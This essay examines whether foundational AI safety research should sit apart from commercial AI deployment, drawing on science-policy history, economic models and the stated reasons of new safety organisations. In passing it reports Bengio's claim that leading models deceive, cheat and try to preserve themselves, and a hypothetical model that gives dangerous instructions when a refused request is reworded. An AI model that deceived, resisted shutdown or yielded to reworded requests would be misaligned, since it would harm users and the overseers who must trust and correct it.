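# Should foundational AI safety research be kept separate from commercial deployment?

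## What would be separated from what

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and keep them from causing serious harm. Companies that sell AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do or fund much of this research. People disagree about whether these companies are the right place for the most general part of it. Suppose, for example, that a researcher at one of them is eight months into a two-year project on a general theory of how language models come to behave as they do. The company plans to release a new model in five weeks, but testers have found that it gives dangerous instructions if a user rewords a request it has just refused. The researcher's manager asks her to spend a month fixing the problem.

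The request is reasonable. The model has a real fault, the public will soon be using it, and few people at the company understand the problem better than she does. She may even learn something from the faulty model that helps the theory. But a company that releases several models a year can have good reason to make the same request several times a year, and a two-year project that loses four months of every year takes three years to finish.

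Her theory is foundational safety research, which here means work on general understanding or methods for safe AI. Such work is judged by what it explains or proves, not by its use in the next product. The repair is applied safety work, which covers testing, safeguards and fixes for a particular model about to go on sale or already in use. Deployment pressure is the influence of release dates, revenue, rivals and incidents on what researchers study, conclude and publish. The manager's request is a mild example, since nobody has told her to give up the theory.

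Work on the same topic can fall on either side of this line. Alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, includes both general theory and last-minute adjustments. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output, one researcher may seek a general account of how models store facts while another uses the same tools to find the cause of one fault in one model. At the theoretical end, the nonprofit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) lists among its aims exact definitions of safety objectives, guarantees that still hold when engineers combine several systems, and proofs that some goals cannot be achieved.

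Whether research is foundational or applied is also a separate question from whether it is done before or after a model's release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) sorts 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, from five companies and six American universities, into pre-release and post-release work. It counts routine testing of a finished model as pre-release, though such testing is applied work. A study of how months of conversation with a chatbot change people's beliefs would need a product already in use, but it could still be foundational. Foundational researchers could therefore be kept away from deployment pressure and still study deployed systems, although the company that exerts the pressure usually also controls access to those systems.

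### The five parts of separation

Full institutional separation means placing research in a body whose money, managers, agenda and publication decisions do not depend on a product business. Most real arrangements are partial, and they are easier to compare one part at a time: money, reporting line, choice of agenda, control of publication, and staff.

Whoever funds research can stop paying for it. The choice of what to fund also has an agenda effect, which means it influences the questions researchers ask, even if the funder never interferes with the results. The reporting line determines who can reassign, promote or dismiss a researcher. It matters most in the case above, because the researcher's manager can lend her out even though her project has its budget and nobody objects to the topic.

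Researchers can choose their own agenda even where a company controls their funding and reporting line. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, he recalled being fairly well insulated as OpenAI's commercial side grew, with room for research that had no commercial application. He thought this would probably be harder now. His recollection of one company shows that this arrangement is possible, but not how common it is.

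Control of publication is the power to delay, alter or block a paper. It is separate from control of the research agenda, but it can take away researchers' freedom to choose what they study. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there combed through drafts, mostly to judge how they would look, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. By this account, topics could go unstudied without anyone forbidding them.

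Staff is the part that people most easily overlook. Separation depends on whether managers can borrow researchers for product work, but also on where researchers come from and where they hope to work next. According to Transformer, the founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, came from the companies that build them. Even when an organization is formally independent of a company, its staff may have friends there, share its assumptions and look for work in the same job market. These ties don't prove bias, and people who have them often know best where to look for problems.

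### A scale of arrangements

The table compares seven arrangements on these five parts, starting with the one closest to a product business. Its entries describe the usual case, and some organisations differ.

| Arrangement | Money | Reporting line | Agenda | Publication | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team in a product group | Product budget | Product manager | Needs of the next release | Company decides | Work on products daily |
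| Research division | Company budget | Research head, then chief executive | Research managers, within company priorities | Company decides | Company can lend them to products |
| Protected team | Promised share of company budget | Often a senior executive outside the product side | Largely the team | Usually company review | Promised time free of product work |
| Company with no products | Investors | Founders | Founders | Founders | No product to be lent to |
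| Nonprofit | Donors and grants | Director and board | Staff, within what donors fund | The nonprofit, unless a contract limits it | Often recruited from companies |
| University group | Grants, university funds, sometimes companies | Department | Professor, within what grants allow | Researchers, unless a partner must approve | Professors and students |
| State institute | Public budget | Ministry or agency | Government mandate | Government rules | Public employees |

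A protected team is a research group inside a company that has promised it a budget, a reporting line or freedom from product work. The promise distinguishes it from an ordinary research division, so its position in the table depends on who can break the promise and what consequences they would face. If the chief executive can withdraw the budget in a bad quarter, the team is effectively an ordinary research division.

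Companies with no products are hard to place on any such scale. Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, has no customers pressing it to move faster. It does have investors, as do the other new research companies that the press calls neolabs. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports a count by The Economist of 29 such companies founded over two years, fewer than 35 per cent of which had released anything commercial. Those without products have no release dates to meet for now, but their investors presumably expect a product eventually, and a company can change its plans.

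Lower down, the order is even looser. A university group is well separated unless it needs a company's data or models. Strauss and colleagues observe that AI companies typically limit academic partners' access tightly and require company approval before publication, so the group gives up one of the five parts, control over publication, to get the material. A state institute doesn't depend on a product business, but it is subject to ministers' timetables, and its mandate may consist mostly of testing current models. The US example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already evaluates models for the federal government, but people in the industry doubt that it has the expertise or money for the hardest cases, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A protected team with a firm five-year promise could well have more freedom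 to set its agenda than a nonprofit that must renew its grants every year.

The table has no column for equipment. Much safety research needs frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and compute (the computing power used to train, run and study them). Companies own most of both. A researcher who moves down the table to gain independence may therefore lose access to the models she wanted to study.

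### Basic and applied research

Separating foundational research from other work requires defining which research is foundational, and people in science policy have argued over a similar line for eighty years. The usual starting point is *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the report that Vannevar Bush, head of the US wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, sent to the president in July 1945. The US National Science Foundation has reissued it with a new foreword (NSF, 2023), and *A New Golden Age* (2026), a White House report to the president on science, still begins from it.

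Bush wrote that basic research is "performed without thought of practical ends" and yields general knowledge of nature. He thought some of it was certain to prove useful, but that nobody could predict which. He argued that industry would give basic research too little attention because it works toward goals fixed in advance and under constant commercial pressure. Universities and endowed institutes should therefore do this research with public money, in his view. He granted that some industrial laboratories were notable exceptions. He placed government laboratories somewhere between basic and applied research, where a state AI institute might also fall today.

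One of his advisory committees, led by Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, put the point more harshly in a report that NSF prints as an appendix. Its members included the heads of Bell Telephone Laboratories and Polaroid, so it had experience of research inside companies. The committee conceded that the boundaries between kinds of research were "by no means clear-cut", but held that each kind needed its own institutional arrangements. It then stated what it called a perverse law, that applied research "invariably drives out pure". The law holds only under pressure for immediate results and where nobody has set up deliberate policies to prevent it, conditions that people who cite it tend to omit. As written, the law is therefore compatible with a well-protected team inside a company, provided that the protection lasts.

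The 1945 report offers only modest evidence for a law that applied research displaces pure research. Research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it applied, rose from $140 million in 1930 to $309 million in 1940. Spending in colleges and universities rose from $20 million to $31 million, while spending by endowed institutes fell from $5.2 million to $4.5 million. Applied research grew faster, but university research still grew by about half. The totals therefore show that the proportions changed, but cannot show that one kind of research displaced the other. Bush also warned that the figures rested on arbitrary definitions.

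Donald Stokes, a political scientist at Princeton, argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that the pursuit of understanding and the pursuit of use don't generally conflict. He replaced the single scale from basic to applied research with two separate questions, whether the work seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. Niels Bohr sought to understand the structure of the atom without a practical use in mind, while Thomas Edison worked toward commercial lighting without seeking fundamental understanding. Louis Pasteur did both, because he studied spoiled wine, anthrax and rabies for practical reasons and laid the foundations of microbiology. His work would belong at both ends of the single scale. Stokes called this kind of work use-inspired basic research.

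Such work also happened in industry. In *Completing the Bush Model*, an essay on the same theme, Stokes describes how Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured. Scientists had never seen such surfaces until industry produced them. Langmuir worked out their physics, won a Nobel Prize for it, and laid the basis for patents that protected the company's market for years. Stokes also interprets Bush more charitably than many critics have. On his reading, Bush's phrase about practical ends sounds like a definition but isn't one, and Bush distinguished basic research by its search for general laws. Historians have continued to examine how far Bush believed in a straight path from basic science to technology, as Backhouse and Maas note in their study of the Bowman committee.

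*RIP*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, rejects the distinction between basic and applied research altogether. It criticizes Stokes for keeping those terms and continuing to classify research by the researcher's initial motive. It proposes "discovery" and "invention" instead, as names for two activities that contribute to each other over decades. In its main example, the transistor, the Bell Labs team had to invent a device to demonstrate the effect it discovered. The essay advises institutions to bring researchers into closer contact instead of dividing them by motive.

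That is a direct objection to separation, and a strong one against any plan that sorts people by how pure their motives are. It is weaker against a definition based on the standard by which others judge the work. The researcher with the two-year theory and the people who repair models before release all want AI to be safe. But her employer has to decide in month eight whether to judge her by the theory or by the repair, and cannot wait fifty years to see how discovery and invention fed each other.

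Almost all foundational safety research belongs in Pasteur's quadrant, since people want a theory of model behaviour largely because they want safe models. Advocates of separation therefore have to argue that a near use, the next release, crowds out a more distant one, rather than make the broader claim that practical aims spoil understanding. Langmuir's story gives some support to opponents of separation, because large models also exhibit behaviour that nobody had seen before companies built them. But the story is a single success chosen to make a point, and it does not show how many of his colleagues spent their careers on the company's immediate problems.

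### Research and auditing

Auditors and researchers need different kinds of freedom, though calls for independent auditing are easily confused with calls for separate research. An auditor gives a verdict on a particular company's model or conduct. The company gains from a favourable verdict and outsiders can seldom repeat the examination, so the company must not be able to dismiss the auditor, choose its staff or withhold its findings. But an auditor can hardly be free of the company's release timetable, because a check on a model is most useful before release.

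A foundational researcher may need freedom only from commercial timetables. Others can check a proof or repeat an experiment no matter who paid for it, if the work is published in enough detail. But companies hold the user logs, the incident reports and the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, as Strauss and colleagues point out, and outsiders cannot check findings that rest on them. Some foundational results are also judgments on commercial products. A proof that a common training method can never make a model reliable, for example, would be bad news for every company that sells models trained that way. Someone working on such a proof needs nearly as much independence as an auditor, above all over publication.

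Current plans for oversight concern auditing and standards much more than research. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give third-party evaluators permanent employee-level access. The same month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a standards body that the three companies plan to set up without government oversight. According to ETV Bharat, it would write benchmarks for the companies' own safety commitments. An auditor founded by such companies would have to prove its independence. A group working on the theory of model behaviour would be damaged less by having the same founders, if they left it alone for long enough.

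People who accept all these distinctions can still disagree about separation. They disagree about whether commercial pressure changes what researchers study or only slows them down, and whether a company can keep the kind of deliberate policy the Bowman committee had in mind once a rival releases a better model. Defenders of company research add that outsiders lose access to the systems that matter, and the two sides dispute how much is lost and whether any arrangement can restore it. They also disagree about whether research insulated for years proves useful to people who build AI, a question on which older fields have a longer record. A group that leaves a company also has to find a new funder, which may steer its work as firmly as the company did.

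## The case for separate organisations

Since 2024, several well-known researchers have founded organisations because they believe companies that sell AI are poor places to work out how to make far more capable systems safe. Four have published their reasons: Safe Superintelligence, LawZero, Resolution and RESI. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. The founders disagree about what to study and whether a separate organisation should be a charity or a company. They also have different complaints about the existing companies, some of which could be resolved by a well-protected team inside a company.

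### Four research programmes

Ilya Sutskever resigned as OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month later (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). The company says its focus on a single product spares its staff the distraction of product cycles and leaves their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

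Sutskever has kept the details of the research private, but he described its direction in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks the basic problem is generalisation, a model's ability to apply what it learned in training to situations the training did not cover. Models do this much worse than people. He suggested that alignment may be hard for the same reason, since a model's grasp of human values is fragile if it generalises badly. Better generalisation would also make better products, so commercial companies have a strong reason to want it. Sutskever's complaint is that they all began spending their money on making models larger, because that is a low-risk investment, whereas nobody can predict what a group of researchers will come up with. Products also use up computing power and researchers' time.

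Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, started LawZero in June 2025 for a different reason. In *Introducing LawZero*, he cites evidence that leading models deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves, and says he wants to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. According to Verdict, LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, would concentrate on understanding the world, while leading companies are building agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions). In Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025), Bengio compared Scientist AI to a detached scientist and said its training principle was completely different, though it could use many recent advances.

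A company might neglect this design because customers pay for AI that carries out tasks, and a system that only explains things is harder to sell. But a company that sells agents might well want a trustworthy non-agentic model to check on them, so the commercial case against Scientist AI is not overwhelming. The Decoder reports that Bengio also told the Financial Times he doubted commercial laboratories such as OpenAI would remain true to their original missions. LawZero is a nonprofit to protect its work from market and government pressure. By January 2026 Bengio's optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin" because of his latest research, he told Fortune (2026). An independent test of Scientist AI would be stronger evidence than a founder's opinion of his own programme.

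Resolution, briefly called Sequent, makes the most detailed argument of the four. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, founded it in 2026 with colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, where he had also been chief scientist, and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Before joining the institute, he worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind.

The founders want good reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. Developers can observe that a model behaves well in training and in tests, but they need to know whether it will keep doing so in long tasks that nobody can supervise closely. Resolution describes two kinds of reason. One would come from a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, which might let researchers rule out certain outcomes based on the training data and process. The other is an asymptotic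 guarantee, a proof that a training method makes the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks. It hopes instead to prove them under simplified assumptions and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it can.

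Resolution's founders think different lines of safety research need each other. In a method called debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can decide who is right. Theorists may show that honest argument is the best strategy, but that result is useless if training never leads the systems to adopt it. Learning theory addresses whether training does so. The founders want both kinds of specialist in one organisation because groups that exchange findings every six months would have few chances to do so if superintelligence arrives in a few years. They admit that all their bets may fail.

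They considered joining an AI company, which would have given them its security, access to its models and a view of its training. They decided against it for two reasons. Their research may uncover obstacles that show that alignment is very difficult, and in that case they "might need to yell", which they think is easier from outside. They also believe that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. A company might promise a newcomer the freedom to try something else, but she would find it hard to resist the more urgent work around her.

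Resolution has no products, yet its founders expect to feel the same pull there. The pull must therefore come partly from their belief that superintelligence is close, and separation from a company does not change that belief. Much of the team also came from a state institute that sells nothing, so Resolution's existence is weak evidence that commercial pressure drives researchers out.

RESI has a closer link to a company, because one of its founders, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. The others are the cryptographers Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Shafi Goldwasser. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. RESI models its approach to AI safety on the history of cryptography. For a long time people designed ciphers, others broke them,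 and the designers patched them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security exactly and invented schemes that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI argues that AI safety needs the same change, because testing can find failures but cannot rule out a whole class of them.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because a cryptographer can say exactly what an eavesdropper must not learn, but nobody has an equally exact definition of harm for a system that gives medical advice or runs a business. RESI's founders partly allow for this, since they would take an impossibility proof as a sign that the problem needs restating. Their case is more about timing than corporate misconduct. A company selling a faulty model has to patch it immediately, whereas the founders want to work out the principles while people are still deciding how to build superintelligence,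 and before AI is too deeply embedded in medicine, finance and defence to refit.

RESI plans to stay in contact with the companies through regular visitors, who would carry ideas in both directions. It expects developers to adopt its methods if better assurance makes models easier to release. Resolution also plans joint projects with the companies, and its founders grant that people inside them are best placed to solve some problems.

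### Refusing to work at the companies

Joe Rogero goes much further, and always tells software engineers who ask him that they should not take a job at a frontier company, even in safety research. In his view, these companies mainly produce research that brings dangerous systems closer, and most of their safety work either helps with the next model or serves as an excuse for building it. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment technique that also made chatbots marketable. People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Rogero credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark safety research, but he doubts that one more researcher would make much difference. He also warns that a researcher who finds something important may have signed an agreement not to share it outside the company.

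Remmelt Ellen objects to safety jobs at AI companies because he thinks the companies can point to their alignment research when they want to recruit idealistic engineers or avoid stricter rules. He complained to a careers-advice organisation that it was listing posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some in engineering support, as AI safety work. Ellen would make an exception for employees who limit what an AI system is for and who may use it, as engineers in other industries do before they make a machine safe, but he doesn't believe the companies' leaders would let them.

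A promise of protected time would not satisfy Rogero or Ellen, because a protected team's excellent work would still improve the company's models and reputation, which is what they fear. But separation removes only part of the problem. Resolution will publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused, and RESI wants companies to use its designs. A company can build a published theory into its next product without employing the theorist. By working elsewhere, she still avoids contributing to the company's other work or lending the company her name. By Rogero's standard, Safe Superintelligence is no better than OpenAI, since he advises people to avoid any organisation that is trying to build AI as capable as humans.

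### Measured and unmeasured work

Foundational research can lose out even at a company whose managers sincerely want it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how. Economists had usually studied workers with a single task, where a bonus simply encourages more effort. When a worker has two tasks, a bonus also affects how she divides her attention between them. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test did not measure.

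In the model, a worker can move effort freely between tasks, and only the total tires her. She enjoys working up to a certain amount, so she is willing to do that much for a fixed salary. Suppose the researcher whose two-year theory project keeps losing months to urgent repairs has ten units of effort to give. She spends *f* units on theory and *r* units on repairs, and the value of her work is √(*f* × *r*), so neither kind of work is worth anything without the other.

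On a fixed salary, she doesn't mind how she divides the ten units. Her manager can ask for five of each, and the value is √25, or 5. Then the company offers her $1,000 for every unit of repair work, which it can measure by counting the faults she fixes. Each unit she moves from theory to repairs now earns her $1,000 and takes no extra effort. She moves all ten, and the value falls to zero. A larger bonus might persuade her to work twelve units, but all twelve would go to repairs. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for contracts that pay a salary plus a fixed rate for measured output. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best such contract has no bonus, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk.

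Most researchers care about their theories, so the actual effect is likely to be milder. Suppose that *f* units of theory give her satisfaction that she values at $2,000 × √*f*. The marginal unit is then worth $1,000/√*f* to her, and she moves effort to repairs until this equals the bonus. With a bonus of $500, she keeps four units for theory and the value of her work is about 4.9. With a bonus of $1,000, she keeps one unit and the value is 3. With no bonus, she would do only theory, and nobody would repair the model. Her employer is therefore right to reward repairs, but can easily reward them too much. Promotion or the gratitude of colleagues in release week could have the same effect as money.

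One remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who can divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. They find that each task should go to only one worker, with the easiest tasks to measure going to one and the hardest to the other. Suppose two researchers on fixed salaries each divide their time equally and together supply ten units of theory and ten of repairs, worth √(10 × 10), or 10. If one instead does only theory on a salary and the other does only repairs with a bonus, the bonus can raise repairs to twelve units without reducing theory. The value rises to √(10 × 12), or about 11, before subtracting the employer's cost for the extra effort.

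Their paper also gives a reason to make the split complete. An office can enforce a ban on personal telephone calls more easily than a rule limiting them to 2 per cent of employees' hours. Similarly, a company could check that its theorists never do release work more easily than it could check that managers borrow them for at most a month each year.

But both workers in this model have the same employer, so the result supports a protected team within a company just as well as a separate organisation. The case for a separate organisation needs a further argument, which Holmstrom and Milgrom do not make, that the executive responsible for keeping the two jobs apart also has several tasks. She sees revenue every quarter, while a better understanding of models may take years to show. If her rewards depend on what she can measure, she has the same reason to neglect theory as the researcher with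 the bonus, and when a release is late she will be tempted to move the theorist onto it. The director of a separate institute would not face that temptation, because the institute has no releases to staff.

A separate institute may still have results to count, however. If it has to show donors a list of papers before they renew its grant, its staff may choose subjects that produce papers quickly. An employer also cannot always separate two tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a factory worker who can always work faster by taking less care. Research and deployment may be hard to separate too, because some theories of model behaviour may begin with faults found during a repair.

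### Freedom early, direction late

In a second economic model, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008, *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*) ask at what stage of research a project should move from a university to a firm. Economists often justify public research by pointing out that a firm cannot keep all the benefits of a basic discovery. Aghion and colleagues set that argument aside by assuming that a firm can own an idea completely. They find that starting in a university can still be worthwhile.

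In their model, an idea passes through a series of stages and earns a prize of *V* only if every stage succeeds. In the simplest version, one scientist works on each stage. If she takes a practical approach, the stage succeeds with probability *p*. If she takes another approach that interests her more, it fails. Nobody knows which approach she will prefer until she has studied the problem, but she will prefer the practical one with probability α.

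A university lets a scientist choose her approach and pays her *R*, the wage she could earn outside science. A firm always makes her take the practical approach. This overrules her with probability 1 − α, and she dislikes being overruled as much as losing a sum *z*, so the firm has to pay her *R* + (1 − α)*z*.

Let Π be the value of the project if the current stage succeeds. The expected payoffs from this stage are:

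- in a firm, *p*Π − *R* − (1 − α)*z*
- in a university, α*p*Π − *R*

The firm's payoff minus the university's is (1 − α)(*p*Π − *z*), so the firm is the better place exactly when *p*Π is greater than *z*. The outside wage drops out because both employers pay it. The probability α doesn't affect the choice either, because the firm gains from giving orders only when the scientist would have chosen something else, and it pays her extra for those same occasions. At the last stage Π is the prize *V*. At earlier stages it is smaller, since more can still go wrong and there are more wages to pay. A project should therefore move from university to firm at most once, and never back.

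Take a project with four stages and a prize of $16 million. Let *p* and α both be one half, the outside wage $100,000, and *z* $1 million. The firm then pays $600,000 for each stage and the university $100,000. This gap is much wider than in real life, so that a short example can show the effect. Working backwards from the last stage gives these figures, in thousands of dollars:

| Stage | Value if the stage succeeds (Π) | *p*Π, to compare with *z* = 1,000 | Payoff in a firm | Payoff in a university | Better place |
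|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 7,400 | 3,900 | Firm |
| 3 | 7,400 | 3,700 | 3,100 | 1,750 | Firm |
| 2 | 3,100 | 1,550 | 950 | 675 | Firm |
| 1 | 950 | 475 | −125 | 137.5 | University |

A firm would expect to lose $125,000 by starting this project, so it would wait and take over after the first success. A university can start the project because it saves more in wages than it loses when the scientist works on something else.

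Aghion and colleagues also work through an example with eight stages in which employers can hire several scientists at once. The best plan keeps the first three stages in the university and gives the project a 7.8 per cent chance of final success. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 per cent, because high wages lead the firm to hire only about two scientists for the second stage. The example favours universities because it assumes their scientists cost nothing. Aghion and colleagues rely on a study by Scott Stern for evidence that scientists accept lower pay in return for freedom. Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found differences of roughly 20 to 30 per cent of salary.

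An extension of the model most closely matches Resolution's complaint. A firm owns an idea that could lead to an applied project two stages from a payoff or a more basic one five stages away. The basic project may be worth more than the applied one at university wages but lose money at the firm's wages. In that case, the firm assigns every scientist to the applied project because only that project is profitable, even though it has no bias against basic research and could manage both.

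In this theory, the university is useful because it can commit to letting scientists choose their own approach. A firm's owner might promise the same, but once the scientists have joined, she can buy equipment that suits only the approach she prefers. In their basic model, Aghion and colleagues assume that she cannot bind herself in advance, which rules out the kind of promise a firm tries to make when it sets up a protected team. They later relax this assumption by giving a firm's scientists some real authority, and report that their main conclusion still holds.

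Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI safety, and they do not all bias the result the same way. Two of them understate the case for separate research. The first is that the firm directs scientists towards whatever makes the project most valuable, whereas an AI company might direct them towards the next release. The second is that the firm collects the whole prize, whereas most of the benefit of preventing a disaster would go to people who never paid the company. If the firm in the example could collect only a quarter of the $16 million, it would lose money even by taking over at stage 2.

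A larger prize weakens the case for separation. Aghion and colleagues prove that the larger the prize, the earlier research should move to a firm. If the prize were $160 million, all four stages would be better done in the firm. People who think that safe superintelligence is worth almost any sum might therefore conclude that scientists need firm direction from the start. The model also has no deadline, so when a scientist spends a year on an interesting side question, the project loses only her wage and a chance of success. If superintelligence may arrive within a few years, her detour could do much more harm.

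Wages are the only expense in the model. If each stage of the four-stage project also required $100,000 of computing, the project would not be worth starting, even in a university.

The organisations that Bengio, Irving and the others have founded are not universities in this sense either. Resolution's research directors have wide autonomy but report to Irving, and Safe Superintelligence is a firm. A nonprofit can direct its scientists as closely as a company can, without selling anything. The model therefore supports leaving researchers free while an idea is far from use, but not keeping the idea away from companies once it is close to working. A theory of how AI models behave that nobody can yet state precisely is at an early stage. Debate may be further along, because researchers can try it on existing AI models.

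### A company with no products

Safe Superintelligence has no customers, but it does have rivals and shareholders. Its founding statement says it plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while making sure safety always remains ahead. It is therefore still racing, and if a competitor seemed about to build superintelligence first, Safe Superintelligence's researchers would have to choose between speed and caution, just as OpenAI's do.

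Hetzner noted at the launch that it was unclear how the founders would pay their bills and earn investors a return. It was still unclear in November 2025, when the company had raised $3 billion. Sutskever told Patel that he was focusing on research for the time being and that how the company would make money would become clear later. He also recalled that Meta had offered to buy the company while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He refused, but a co-founder who had been its chief executive left for Meta. The company stayed independent because Sutskever wanted it to, and another founder might have accepted the offer.

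In the same interview, he answered "Maybe" when asked whether the company still planned to release nothing before superintelligence. He still saw merit in avoiding what he called the rat race, because companies in the market have to make difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because there is value in having powerful AI out in the world where people can see what it does. He argued that reading an essay about future AI has much less effect than seeing the AI at work. Over the past year, he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, which he said might affect the company's plans. Even if the company did go straight for superintelligence, he expected it to release the result in steps.

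Sutskever had not abandoned the 2024 plan, but he no longer treated it as settled. His reasons for an earlier release were more about preparing the public than earning revenue, but such a release could still bring back customers, complaints and release dates. He also guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away, which is a long time for investors to wait.

A nonprofit has no shareholders who could demand a product, so LawZero, Resolution and RESI are less exposed to this objection. Their dependence on donors is a separate problem, and Resolution says its only donor at first is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Nonprofit status can also change. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that was supposed to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. It later created a for-profit arm for outside investors because, according to Hetzner,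 its chief executive, Sam Altman, needed to pay for computing. The three nonprofits could face the same choice if their research came to need a similar amount of computing.

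## The case for research inside AI companies

People who want safety research to stay inside AI companies disagree about how to organize it. Some would spread it through the teams that build models, so that nobody could treat safety as another department's problem. Others would keep a distinct group of safety researchers who work closely with the newest models but not on products. The two camps would disagree, for example, about whether a researcher developing a theory over two years should join a product team or be kept off product work.

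### Safety as everyone's job

In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had formed the previous summer to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Days later, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* (2024) that this was probably healthy. He thinks a separate safety team tends to become an internal watchdog. Engineers start to see it as an opponent and discount its warnings, as he believes happened before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. The team also sees only part of a complicated system, so it may end up checking that employees follow rules instead of looking for new dangers, which is how he interprets the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. He points out that OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team because making AI smarter is already everybody's job,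 and concludes that every team should likewise be responsible for safety, with some central oversight.

Ball acknowledges that all four accidents had several causes. In all four, a separate safety team failed, but he offers no comparison with organisations that had no such team. The shuttle accidents could even support the opposite lesson, since managers ignored correct warnings from the safety team, which may have needed more authority. The four accidents also concern applied safety, such as whether a particular shuttle was fit to fly, whereas a group that studies how models learn doesn't routinely tell engineers that they may not launch.

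Ball partly concedes this, since he accepts that the Superalignment team did core research and that part of his argument fits it badly. One of his readers replied that the team was a research project with its own findings, never a watchdog, and that OpenAI had a separate trust and safety team that was closer to Ball's description.

People who share Ball's view sometimes compare AI with bridges, where the engineers who design a bridge also make sure it won't fall down. But those engineers can calculate loads because other people worked out how beams bend and metals weaken, often without any particular bridge in mind. AI developers have no comparable theory, and foundational researchers are trying to supply one.

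Even if everyone at a company wants AI to go well, they might neglect theory because their managers reward visible results too heavily, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks. Or theory might need people who practise it full-time, which would be true even in a company with perfect incentives. The need for specialists is a good reason to have a separate group, but their skill doesn't depend on who owns the group.

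Spreading safety work across a company's teams also leaves no team with a reason to do general research. Suppose a theory would take one researcher 100 weeks to develop and would save each of 20 product teams ten weeks of repairs. The company would spend 100 weeks to save 200, but a team that supplied the researcher would spend 100 weeks to save only ten of its own, so each team would sensibly decline. If the theory applied only to models that nobody has built yet, no team would save anything for now. Somebody above the teams has to fund the research, and Ball's central overseers would check other people's work rather than do their own research.

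Ball's better argument comes from the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the alignment technique that also made ChatGPT useful to the public. Joe Rogero criticizes the companies for this, but Ball takes it as a sign that nobody can cleanly separate safety research from research that makes models more capable. Ball is right that a separate group could not keep its discoveries out of products. But a company can give people time for long projects without first deciding whether the results will sell.

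He also thinks it is absurd to expect one team in one company to solve alignment, and would rather have many competing plans than a single one. That is as good a reason to support organisations outside the companies as to involve more teams inside them.

### Learning from deployment

OpenAI has a different reason for keeping safety research close to products, which is that people learn things from a released model that they could not have learned in advance. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, the company describes a change of mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task at least as well as a person. It once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. The only way to prepare was to practise, by treating weak models with more caution than they deserved, and OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model for that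 reason. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI improves gradually, so the next system will resemble the current one.
2. Theory and laboratory tests cannot reveal every way in which a system may fail.
3. When people use a system, they run into some of the failures that tests missed.
4. Developers can use what they learn from those failures to make the next system safer.
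5. Releasing models in steps therefore helps safety.

OpenAI is right that tests can miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of catching it. A product that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such answers daily, and no group of researchers could simulate that much use.

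However, developers can sometimes learn from a model's use without having customers. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited use by its staff exposed failures its tests had missed. If an institute that sells nothing had a model, it could also let a few hundred people do real work with it, though it would miss the rarest failures and the most inventive misuse.

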